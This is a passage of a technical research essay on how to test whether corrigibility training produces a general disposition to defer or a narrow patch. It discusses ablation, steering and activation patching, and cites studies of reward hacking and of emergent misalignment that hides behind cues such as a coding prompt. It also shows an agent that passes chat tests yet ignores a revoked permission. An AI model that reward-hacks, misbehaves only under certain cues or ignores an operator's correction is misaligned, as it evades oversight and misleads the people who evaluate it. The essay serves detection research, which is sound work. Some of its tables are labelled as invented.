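Suppose the researcher found a feature in shutdown dialogues. The fine-tuned model accepts shutdown 90 per cent of the time, the same model with the feature removed 50 per cent, and the base model 40 per cent. The share of the fine-tuning effect removed is (90 − 50) / (90 − 40) = 0.8. In a held-out scenario where the operator revokes a permission, the three models accept the decision 85, 80 and 45 per cent of the time, so the share removed is (85 − 80) / (85 − 45) = 0.125.

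The feature accounts for most of the behaviour that training added in shutdown scenarios but very little of what it added in permission scenarios, which suggests a cause specific to shutdown. Something else produces most of the deference to revoked permissions. It could be another patch or the rest of a broader disposition that includes this feature.

With 200 independent prompts in each condition, the 95 per cent margin of error on either share is about 0.18, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap. The margin grows quickly when training has added little. Before training, Kaplan's Qwen model accepted oversight in 91.4 per cent of its answers with reasoning on. If training raised this to 97 per cent and ablation brought it down to 95, the share removed would be 0.36 with a margin of about 0.65, which is too imprecise to be useful. Nadaf reports a ratio only when the confidence interval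 of its denominator excludes zero, and the same rule is sensible here.

The share can also exceed 1. If ablation reduced shutdown acceptance to 30 per cent, the share would be 60/50 = 1.2, because it would have removed some deference that the model had before training. Ablating the same feature in the base model shows how much of the fall is unrelated to the training.

### Leave one kind of correction out

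One held-out scenario could be unusual, so a more thorough design leaves out each kind of correction in turn, finds the feature using only the other kinds, and measures the share removed on the kind left out. If the company's researcher had four kinds (shutdown, retraining, monitoring and permissions), they would repeat the search four times. Each time, they must also choose the layer and ablation strength using only the other three kinds. If they tried twenty layers on permission prompts and kept the best, those prompts would no longer be held out. The lowest of the four shares matters as much as the average.

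This design can expose separate patches even if the training data covered all four kinds of scenario. If each kind has its own patch, removing a feature found in the shutdown, retraining and monitoring scenarios should have little effect on deference about permissions.

The training and test scenarios have to be different kinds of situation. Davaripour's small Qwen experiment on shutdown used separate families of scenario for the two. By contrast, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used items from one benchmark to study a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that predicted, before the model began its answer, how it would respond. Removing the direction cut the natural rate of the behaviour by more than half. Repeating the ablation on complementary items from the same benchmark had a stronger effect, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. This is good evidence that the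 direction is stable, but the items were too similar to test whether it works in an unfamiliar kind of situation.

### Zero is not a neutral value

Projecting out a direction sets the activation's coordinate along it to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such interventions on a common scale. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If the coordinate is a on one prompt and b on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing a with the value v is a dose of

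λ = 2(m − v) / (b − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the coordinate alone, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

Suppose a candidate feature has the value 12 when the operator revokes a permission and 8 on a matched ordinary instruction. Dose is measured on a scale where 12 is +1 and 8 is −1, with a midpoint of 10. Replacing 12 with 0 to remove the feature is then a dose of 2 × (10 − 0) / (8 − 12) = −5. This pushes the model far past its state on ordinary instructions, and a large fall in deference might come from that push.

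A gentler ablation replaces the coordinate with its average c on matched prompts without oversight:

h′ = h − (h·u)u + cu

The result depends on which direction the researcher ablates. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that, in a model's last layer, ablating the direction that best discriminated between the classes had the least effect. A direction that identifies oversight prompts perfectly may likewise be a poor choice for testing whether the model uses that information.

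### Random directions and general damage

Any intervention disturbs the model a little, so researchers usually repeat the removal with random directions at the same layers. Jalal-Kamali's random direction, for example, changed nothing. This control is necessary but fairly easy to pass. In a model whose activations contain 5,120 numbers, four random directions hold on average less than 0.1 per cent of an activation's squared length, while a feature the model uses may hold far more. A harder control is to remove an unrelated feature about as strong as the candidate, such as one for formal writing.

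A large effect may also occur only because the ablation has damaged the model. An agent that can no longer keep track of its instructions will ignore a revoked permission. Researchers therefore also need to measure behaviour that the ablation should leave unchanged. The percentages below for the company's model are invented.

| Version of the trained model | Accepts shutdown | Accepts a revoked permission (held out) | Finishes ordinary tasks | States its current permissions correctly |
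|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 90 | 85 | 88 | 96 |
| Broad cause of deference removed | 50 | 52 | 87 | 95 |
| Local cause of deference removed | 50 | 80 | 87 | 95 |
| General damage | 50 | 48 | 41 | 60 |
| Recognition of corrections removed | 50 | 50 | 86 | 35 |

With base rates of 40 and 45 per cent, general damage gives shares of 0.8 for shutdown and 0.925 for permissions. These shares alone would look like better evidence of a disposition than the shares from removing a real one. General damage can be recognised because performance on ordinary tasks also falls.

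Damage can also make a model seem more deferential, for example if it stops making tool calls. Researchers should score incoherent or empty answers separately. They should also check general ability, ordinary agreement, and refusal of harmful requests.

### Nadaf's experiments on emergent misalignment

Nadaf's July 2026 preprint applies many of these tests to emergent misalignment, which is a broad behaviour but not corrigibility. All the measurements use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

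Nadaf looked for the cause in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote a response under a neutral system prompt, then processed that response under two other prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and one describing the same speaker as cautious. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations should reflect the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged this difference over the response, repeated the procedure with varied descriptions, and kept the four main directions of the differences. This gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains (code, medicine, finance and sport).

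The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Two random subspaces of the same size would overlap by about 0.0008. Overlap ranged from 0.479 to 0.545 across the six pairs of domains, so the average is not the result of one unusually similar pair.

A reckless speaker may also write in a particular style, so Nadaf built subspaces for style and topic in the same way. The style subspaces overlapped one another by 0.801, even more than the persona subspaces did, which is unsurprising because formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code. The core that the persona subspaces share overlapped the core that the style subspaces share by 0.182. The persona therefore has a stylistic component, but about 82 per cent of its core lies outside style. The core's overlap with topic was 0.097.

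A researcher could use this method to study corrigibility. They would run the model on the same reply twice, once after a description of a speaker who accepts correction and once after a description of one who resists it, in dialogues about shutdown, retraining, monitoring and permissions. They would again need to control for style, because deferential speakers tend to be polite.

Nadaf then removed the subspace at different times and added it to the untouched model.

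| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from the fine-tuned model while it answers | 36.0% of the misalignment disappeared | −1.6% with a random subspace removed |
| Add it to the original model | Up to 45.4% of answers were misaligned | No misalignment with a random vector |
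| Remove it from the weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.6% of answers were misaligned | 26.7% without the removal |

The original model gave no misaligned answers, so the share removed by taking out the subspace after training is 0.36, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.17 to 0.52. When the subspace was removed during training, broad misalignment did not form by another route. Someone who had tested only the finished model might therefore have wrongly dismissed the subspace as a minor cause. Other parts of the model may carry the remaining two thirds of the behaviour after training, or removing the subspace then may be a weaker operation. Nadaf's measurements don't distinguish these explanations.

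Adding the subspace at increasing strengths raised the misalignment rate from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of the answers remained coherent. At the highest of these strengths, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned model on seven of the eight main questions. At even higher strengths, the text became incoherent.

Nadaf also checked for one form of general damage. Removing the subspace might have disrupted the model's usual assistant character, because the subspace overlapped considerably with a direction for that character. When Nadaf took the assistant direction out of the subspace and repeated the removal during training, misalignment was again zero.

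### What the removal also took away

The intervention that prevented broad misalignment also eliminated the narrow behaviour. The model's score for giving the bad advice it was fine-tuned on fell from 0.902 to 0, although Nadaf had required it to stay within 5 points. The narrow and broad scores come from the same alignment ratings, so this drop is not an independent finding. Still, the removal may have taken away the model's capacity to represent any bad character.

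This makes the experiment less useful for studying breadth. Ideally, the model would still have learned to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere. For corrigibility, a researcher could remove a candidate feature throughout training and see whether the model still learns to accept shutdown announcements. If it does, but no longer defers when someone revokes a permission, the feature was probably responsible for the spread from shutdown to permissions. If both behaviours disappear, the experiment cannot separate them.

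Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after fine-tuning, and none removed the disposition. The first was meant to separate the general disposition from the ability to portray a bad author and remove only the disposition. The second subtracted the persona component from the weight changes, but this component made up only 0.3 per cent of them. The third removed the persona directions from the weights that write into the residual stream.

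To see whether this last edit had removed the disposition or only suppressed it, Nadaf added the persona directions back to the activations at increasing strengths. Misaligned answers became more likely at the same strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again, about 97 per cent of it lay inside the space that the edit had cleared. All three edits used closely related directions in the weights, so other edits might work. The tests also compared only the probabilities of prepared answers and did not judge freely written ones.

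The study covers one model at one size, with one fine-tuning method. Nobody appears to have replicated the full set of experiments. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt repeated the removal during training at two other model sizes and that misalignment fell in both. In their 7-billion-parameter model, however, steering away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. Steering away from a feature can evidently have the opposite effect from projecting it out.

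The random control also has a weakness, because Nadaf matched the number of dimensions and the layers but not how much of the activations the subspace accounted for. Nadaf's own fine-tunes on insecure code misbehaved in only 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the supposedly harmless educational versions. The removal experiments used different fine-tunes, but these results show how variable emergent misalignment is.

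### Steering corrigibility

Most experiments on corrigibility have steered released models. These experiments can show that a direction changes a model's answers, but not that corrigibility training created or strengthened that direction.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition, which became the usual method. Mayne and colleagues later used it to make their corrigibility vector from multiple-choice questions. The outcome measure was the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions.

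| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Asks for corrigible behaviour | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Asks for the opposite | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Steering worked in both directions and barely changed scores on a general knowledge test. The vector's effect depended a lot on context. Adding it raised the probability by 26 points without a system prompt, but by only 6 when the prompt asked for the opposite behaviour. The test questions were of the same kind as those used to make the vector, so the experiment provides little evidence about revoked permissions in agent work.

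An average effect can hide effects in the wrong direction. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of steering on each question separately, using 40 datasets and two models. In several datasets, steering moved nearly half of the inputs away from the intended answer. The corrigibility dataset was among the easier ones to steer, but the effects still varied widely. Steering also worked better when the corrigible answer was option B, even though the data used to make the vector balanced the options. An ablation study should therefore present each question in both orders and report how many individual answers move the wrong way.

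In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found two properties that predict which behaviours can be steered reliably. Across 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, steering worked better when the activation differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector. A researcher can calculate both properties before steering. If the differences from shutdown and permission questions point in unrelated directions, their average is unlikely to represent either well. Braun also found that different prompt formats produced clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, with similar overall performance. Removing one of these vectors may therefore leave the model with other ways of producing the behaviour.

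More recently, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, offered an explanation for steering that backfires. They measured how sharply a model's chance of giving the intended answer curves as the steering vector changes:

H = ∇²ᵥ L(v)

Tiny changes along the directions where the average loss on the intended answer curves most can have large effects that differ from one input to the next. These directions made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the steering vector's squared length, but steering along them alone moved between 53 and 100 per cent of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, task and layer.

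Subtracting this small component barely changed the vector, but the edited vector gave better results than the original in all 25 comparisons on longer answers. The tasks covered sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, so the explanation has not been tested for corrigibility. Still, if a deference vector gives a surprising result, it would be worth checking whether its sharp component is the cause.

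### Side effects on refusal

Steering with a corrigibility vector can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a vector made by the 2023 method, which raised its compliance with 320 harmful requests from 28.7 to 45.0 per cent.

This result gives reason to suspect that the vector contains a good deal of plain agreement, because agreeing with whoever is speaking would make a model more helpful to people with harmful requests, while deferring to legitimate authority should not. It does not prove this, since steering can also disrupt refusal for unrelated reasons.

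Aravindan and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of the corrigibility vector. In Qwen this did not fully restore refusals, and in a Llama model it weakened the effect on corrigibility. They had more success optimising a new vector to produce the same later activations as the corrigibility vector on harmless prompts, and the same ones as the unsteered model on harmful prompts. The new vector kept the increase in corrigible answers and brought harmful compliance below its original level. Corrigibility and harmful compliance are therefore partly separable, at least on multiple-choice questions. Each vector needs its own optimisation, and the method depends on finding example prompts that separate the wanted effect from the unwanted one.

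Davaripour steered a small Qwen model towards accepting shutdown, but this changed only 2 of the 84 held-out cases in which the detector had recognised a shutdown and the model initially chose to keep running. In both, the model had already chosen to stop when the same options appeared in the other order, so steering mostly resolved an inconsistency in its choices. Steering changed no decisions on control tasks.

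Davaripour tested one direction in one layer at five strengths, and rejected any change that made the model much less likely to give a valid answer. The low success rate might mean that this direction has little to do with shutdown decisions, or equally that the layer was wrong, the strengths were too low or the behaviour needs several directions.

### When removing the feature changes very little

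If ablating the feature doesn't change the behaviour, the feature may be irrelevant, it may be one of several that support the behaviour, or other parts of the network may compensate for its loss.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation, though imperfect and noisy, when individual attention heads were removed across a wide range of text. In both cases, ablation made components look less important than they were.

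Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts don't change how they work when something is missing. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. Many later components normally push against these neurons. When the researchers weakened the neurons' signal, the opposition weakened too, and past a certain point the same components began to support the correct answer. Within the normal range of activations, a component's contribution followed a straight line:

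E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose, "own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is negative for a component that opposes the signal.

Suppose a deference feature adds 10 points to a model's preference for stopping, and a later component contributes 1 point on its own and has a γ of −4. With the feature intact (λ = 1), the component contributes −3, so the total is 7. With the feature at its midpoint (λ = 0), the feature contributes nothing and the component contributes 1, so the total is 1. Removing the feature therefore lowers the total by only 6 points, although the feature itself added 10.

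Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, and 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. They chose components whose weights were associated with words for truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, such responses could affect comparisons of the share removed. The difference between a share of 0.8 on shutdown and 0.125 on permissions could partly reflect later components opposing the feature more strongly in permission scenarios, rather than the feature playing a smaller role there.

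Several checks can make a null result more informative:

- Apply the same procedure to a feature already known to control a behaviour in that model, such as refusal. If this has no effect either, the procedure is probably at fault.
- Train a new classifier on the activations after ablation. If it can still predict whether the model will defer, the researcher has missed part of the relevant information.
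- Remove related features together, and try several doses instead of only zero.
- Add the feature to the reference fine-tune in the held-out scenario. If deference rises, the feature can at least affect that kind of decision.

If ablating the feature has a large effect in the scenario where the researcher found it, but still has none in the held-out scenario after these checks, a local cause becomes much more likely.

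### How a patch can pass

Ablating a feature can reduce deference in every scenario because the model no longer recognises the situation, even though it is just as willing to defer. For example, an agent that no longer registers that the operator has revoked its permission will keep using the database, even if it would have stopped had it understood.

Removing a feature can reduce deference in a held-out scenario even if the model has only context-specific patches. The model might have separate rules for shutdown, retraining and monitoring that all rely on the same feature to detect corrections. Removing that feature would reduce deference in all three situations, even if one was left out of the feature search, because the search could find the feature in the other two. The share of deference removed might be 0.8 each time, although the model has learned nothing that would make it defer when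 it loses a permission.

The share of the training gain that ablation removes may not reveal context-specific rules, even when the test uses a kind of correction that was missing from the training data. If the base model accepts revoked permissions 45 per cent of the time and the trained model 46 per cent, training has added almost nothing for ablation to remove. That small gain is evidence against a general disposition, so the researcher should check the gain before calculating the share.

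Researchers can also ask the ablated model a factual question about its situation, such as which permissions it currently has. In the earlier table, the model that lost recognition answers correctly 35 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the model that lost a broad cause of deference. A model has lost its willingness to defer if it correctly says it has lost write access but still uses the old password, whereas one that says it still has access probably no longer recognises the correction.

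If this check fails, the model could still have a general disposition to defer. Such a disposition depends on recognising corrections, just as patches do, so removing that recognition would disable either one. The researcher would have to look for another feature, perhaps in a later layer, whose removal reduces deference while the model still describes the correction accurately.

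## Locate which part of the prompt the behaviour depends on

Removing a feature only helps if the researcher has found the right one. Activation patching doesn't require finding a feature first, because it replaces all the activations that training changed at chosen tokens in the prompt. It can show whether the company's model defers because of activations at the tokens that establish the training context or at tokens that appear in every conversation.

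### Chat templates and activation patching

A chat model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, which a chat template arranges and divides with markers. The system prompt comes first and can contain a developer's standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant". A short user header and the user's message follow. The assistant header comes last and marks the start of the model's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1, where the assistant header is the word "assistant" between special markers, followed by line breaks. This header is the same in every conversation, whereas system prompts differ between deployments.

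Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at a system prompt are the same whatever the user writes next. Training can change those activations so that the model becomes more deferential in general, but they can't reflect the later revocation of a particular permission. The activations at the assistant header can, because the header comes after the user's message.

In the standard form of patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe, a researcher overwrites some of a model's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. *Weight Patching* (2026) defines a cross-model version, which keeps the input fixed and takes the activations from another model. To find what a trained behaviour relies on, the researcher:

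1. runs the original model on a prompt and saves its activations at every layer and token;
2. runs the trained model on the same prompt, and at one layer ℓ overwrites its activations at the chosen tokens P;
3. lets the trained model compute the remaining layers and write its answer;
4. repeats this over many prompts and compares the rate of the behaviour with and without the replacement.

The second step is

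h_trained(ℓ, t) ← h_original(ℓ, t) for every token t in P

A large fall means the behaviour relied on what training changed at those tokens. Patching from the trained model into the original tests whether those changes are enough to produce the behaviour.

### 120 models and 15 system prompts

Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the narrowness score, used patching in October 2026 to study why some trained behaviours spread and others stay in their training context. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, agreeing with wrong arithmetic, and reward hacking (here, writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem). They trained each model on each behaviour 15 times, each time adding one of 15 system prompts to all the training examples, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are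 a helpful assistant", descriptions of an angel and a merchant, and a string of gibberish. They then tested every fine-tuned model under its own prompt and the others.

They proposed that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it adopts without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour under other system prompts. Training in a context close to the default would change this persona, so the trained behaviour would spread to other contexts, whereas training in a distant context would change only a persona specific to that context. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives some support to the first part of this idea by linking the default persona to a direction in a model's activations.

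To measure distance from the default, Zhao and colleagues ran each original model on 10,000 web texts under a system prompt s and averaged the activations at the last input token. With μ(s) as that average, the distance is

d(s) = average over middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))]

The larger this distance was before training, the narrower the behaviour tended to be afterwards. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The abstract describes a correlation with similarity, but the study measures distance. Distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness between contexts in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues use it to rank training contexts, not to predict how far a given behaviour will spread. A system prompt could also be far from the default just because its text is strange, so the measure isn't specific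 to personas.

### Which tokens the behaviours relied on

For goblins and reward hacking, the researchers also patched activations one layer at a time, either at the prefix (the system prompt and user header) or at the assistant header. When goblin mentions were narrow, patching the prefix reduced them substantially and patching the assistant header did little. The model trained as a helpful assistant, which mentioned goblins under many prompts, showed the opposite pattern. For reward hacking, the assistant header mattered more in most models, but the prefix became more important as the behaviour became narrower.

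The effects were only partial. In the model trained to reward-hack as a helpful assistant, replacing the header's activations at layer 16 of 36 reduced reward hacking from 72 to 46 per cent. Replacing them in the first nine layers or the last sixteen left the behaviour intact. Later layers can probably rebuild the behaviour after an early replacement, since training changed them too. By the late layers, the relevant information may already have moved from the header to other tokens.

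Zhao and colleagues patched each model only under its own training prompt, so the result doesn't show which tokens a broad behaviour depends on in an unfamiliar context, which is what the company most wants to know.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, also found that behaviours depend on the prompt's fixed tokens. On 12 tasks, they swapped the key-value cache, the stored information through which earlier tokens influence later ones, between three models and their fine-tuned versions. Behaviours such as answering in German, sycophancy and emergent misalignment mostly moved with the cache, while skills such as extracting records from text mostly did not. The effect came mostly from a few system-prompt and template tokens.

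Those tokens were identical in every training example, and fine-tuning may store a behaviour at whichever positions stay constant, which complicates the position test. If the company varied the system prompt during training, the assistant header would still be constant, and the behaviour might be stored there even if it remained specific to shutdown.

The learning rate also affects how much the behaviour depends on the prompt cache. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German, then replaced nearly all of its prompt cache with the original model's. Models trained at learning rates up to 0.00001 stopped answering in German, but at 0.0002 they still did so 86 per cent of the time. Patching results are therefore comparable only between models trained in the same way.

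### Making a behaviour broader or narrower

The system prompts in the 120-model experiment differed in more than their distance from the default, so the correlation alone can't show that distance matters. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the distance while keeping the prompt's wording fixed. They first used 8,000 unrelated web texts to train the model under one system prompt to reproduce the answers it gave by default, and then taught it the target behaviour. The table gives the later narrowness scores for a "playful mentor" prompt.

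| Training before the target behaviour | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor prompt matched to the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor prompt matched to an amnesiac persona | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Two unrelated personas matched to each other | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching a prompt to the default reduced narrowness in all nine conditions tested. The wording stayed the same, so odd wording can't explain this. Removing 94 per cent of the prompt's distance from the default reduced goblin narrowness by only about a sixth, so distance isn't the whole explanation either. Matching two unrelated personas also reduced the narrowness of sycophancy by 9 points while hardly changing the distance, so some of that effect may come from extra training of any kind.

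Earlier training can also broaden what a model learns next, even when it taught a different behaviour. After goblin training under the default prompt, sycophancy learned under other prompts had a narrowness of 7.4 instead of 20.7. When both stages taught goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8, but the first stage alone produced goblins in 46.4 per cent of answers outside the second stage's context. The earlier training did help the later training to spread, since adding the second stage raised this rate by 21.6 points to 68.0 per cent, while the second stage alone produced goblins in only 0.4 per cent of these answers.

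To confine a behaviour, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's answers under the default prompt:

loss = task loss + KL(original ‖ trained)

KL measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. In Qwen models trained to reward-hack under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty reduced reward hacking under other prompts from 69.5 to 10.7 per cent. Reward hacking under the training prompt rose slightly, from 69.0 to 74.2 per cent. The penalty covered only the default prompt, but it also mostly stopped the behaviour from spreading to other prompts. This supports the idea that behaviours spread through something the contexts share.

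With reinforcement learning, a similar penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every tested prompt, including the training prompt. The penalty therefore suppressed the behaviour in this case instead of confining it.

Training on a mixture of the task data and the original model's default answers confined reward hacking about as well as the penalty did. A company might add such answers to its corrigibility data to preserve the model's other abilities. If all the corrigibility examples had the same system prompt, this precaution could turn what would have been a general disposition into a patch that works only under that prompt.

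### A proposed check for corrigibility training

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Loos and Eberle tested corrigibility, so this check is a proposal. The researcher would use a reference fine-tune as the source of the replacement activations, so the effects of general training cancel out. They would patch the system prompt, the operator's message and the assistant header separately. They would do this in chat under the training system prompt, in chat under a new one, and in agent work with tools, including a kind of correction absent from the corrigibility data.

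The invented figures below show how often two versions of the company's model might defer. The reference fine-tune defers in 40 per cent of chats and 45 per cent of agent tasks.

| Activations replaced | General disposition, chat | General disposition, agent work | Patch, chat | Patch, agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 85 | 90 | 47 |
| System prompt | 84 | 80 | 52 | 46 |
| Assistant header | 55 | 56 | 86 | 46 |

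In chat, replacing the system prompt's activations removes 12 per cent of the training gain from the model with a general disposition and 76 per cent from the model with a patch. In agent work, the model with a patch gains 2 points, which is too little to trace to a particular part of the prompt.

The check needs several controls:

- Put the trained model's own activations back in. Nothing should change.
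- Replace an equal number of tokens elsewhere, because a system prompt may have hundreds of tokens and the assistant header only a few. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a similar control, with random attention heads matched in number.
- Patch between two reference fine-tunes that differ only in their random seed, to see how much deference changes by chance.
- Check that the patched model can still finish ordinary tasks and state its current permissions.
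- Count attempts to continue working as well as explicit refusals. On the software bugs that Biyani and colleagues used, only 17 per cent of non-compliant responses formally postponed or refused the shutdown.

The researcher should judge the result by the model's behaviour, not by how closely the patched activations match the reference's. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal similarity to a target persona does not always match how strongly the model expresses that persona.

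Before training, the company could also measure how far its planned system prompts are from the default. If the relationship holds for corrigibility, prompts close to the default should produce broader deference. This takes little compute because it only requires running the original model.

### When the cue is somewhere in a long log

Zhao and colleagues used fixed system prompts and left open whether their results extend to contexts that build up over several turns or come from a document. Oversight cues often appear in such contexts. For example, an operator might revoke one of an agent's permissions after forty tool calls, in a log that has a separate assistant header for each of the model's turns. *The Assistant Axis* reports that some natural conversations move a model away from its default persona, so a distance measured at the start may not hold later.

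A researcher can adapt the check by dividing the log at the operator's message and replacing all activations before it, at every layer, with those from the reference. These earlier activations cannot depend on the message. If deference falls, the deference relied on the state that the earlier log had produced in the trained model. Otherwise, it relies mainly on how the model processes the message and what follows. Extending the replaced section token by token, as Loos and Eberle did, can then locate the change more precisely.

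### A gate stored at the shared tokens

A behaviour that relies on shared tokens can still depend on context, because the assistant header's activations can depend on the entire prompt. For example, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represented a request's harmfulness mainly at its last token, and whether to refuse mainly at the template tokens after it. Leaving out those template tokens reduced Llama 3 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96 to 58.9 per cent. If a model can represent a decision about a particular request at these tokens, it could also represent "this is a chat, so defer" there.

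It could do so before the layers that a researcher patches. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, swapped activations between models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, while the models judged whether statements were true. By the middle layers, the tokens after the statement carried what post-training had changed. In lower layers, the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one of four models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied phrases that make a model switch language and found that the trigger is represented in the first 7.5 to 25 per cent of the network's depth. In Qwen3-4B that would be roughly layers 3 to 9, but Zhao and colleagues averaged their patching results over layers 11 to 19. A sweep should therefore start at the first layer.

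Even a full sweep can miss a gate. Training might leave the system prompt's activations unchanged and alter only how the assistant header uses them. Replacing those activations with the reference's would then have no effect, because the reference's identify the context just as well. Deference would fall only when the researcher patched the header, which is the same result a general disposition would give.

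The researcher can look for such a gate by patching activations from one context into another within the trained model. Suppose the model complies when a user revokes a permission in chat but ignores the same message in agent work. The researcher saves the activations at the assistant header in the chat and inserts them at the same position in the agent's run. If the agent then stops, the header activations probably carry the gate's result. As a control, the researcher can insert header activations from a chat with an ordinary instruction, which should not make the agent stop.

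Inserting activations from another context may push the model into an unusual state, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) suggests may make the results unreliable. But finding a feature that detects the chat format can't replace this test, because near-perfect detectors of a language-switching trigger in *LLM Forensics* (2026) did not necessarily control the switch. Swapping activations between contexts also requires the researcher to know at least one context in which the model fails to defer.

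## Search for conditions that switch the behaviour off, then weigh the results

The earlier tests may miss a context in which the model fails to defer. Suppose the company runs all of them in chat. Its trained model accepts shutdown, retraining and revoked permissions, however the operator words them. The same feature is active in every kind of correction, and removing it eliminates most of the deference that training added, even for a kind of correction that wasn't used to find the feature. A general disposition would produce these results, but so would one that operates only in chat, in which case the company's agent would still use the old password.

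A gated disposition behaves exactly like a general one whenever the conditions it depends on are met, so tests run only under those conditions can't tell the two apart. Testers often hold some conditions constant without noticing. Every test might have a system prompt, be in English or take place early in a conversation, and the disposition could depend on any of these. In Kaplan's experiment, letting the model reason before it answered hid most of the effect of training.

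### Misbehaviour behind a cue

The most detailed evidence about such gates comes from research on emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines three remedies: mixing the harmful training examples with harmless ones, training the model on harmless examples afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that makes the harmful behaviour seem acceptable. With each remedy, models did well on the usual test of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the training.

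In the main mixing experiment, the harmful examples were insecure code and the harmless ones were ordinary helpful chats. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three times on each mixture and asked every question 100 times. They then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

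| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Someone who used only the standard questions would have concluded that mixing in harmless data had almost eliminated the misalignment, even when nine tenths of the data was harmful. With the coding prompt, some misalignment appeared when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure code. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate proportion of insecure code and fell at higher ones, which is not visible in the averages. Six training runs at each of the key proportions confirmed this pattern.

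A behaviour can also depend on the topic of the prompt. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues wrote recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish. GPT-4o, trained on a set in which a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When the user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent were.

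Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. The researchers took models trained entirely on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 helpful chats. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The coding prompt still triggered some, but they made up only 0.41 per cent of answers. That is roughly ten out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), all to two of the questions.

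### When the remedy supplies the cue

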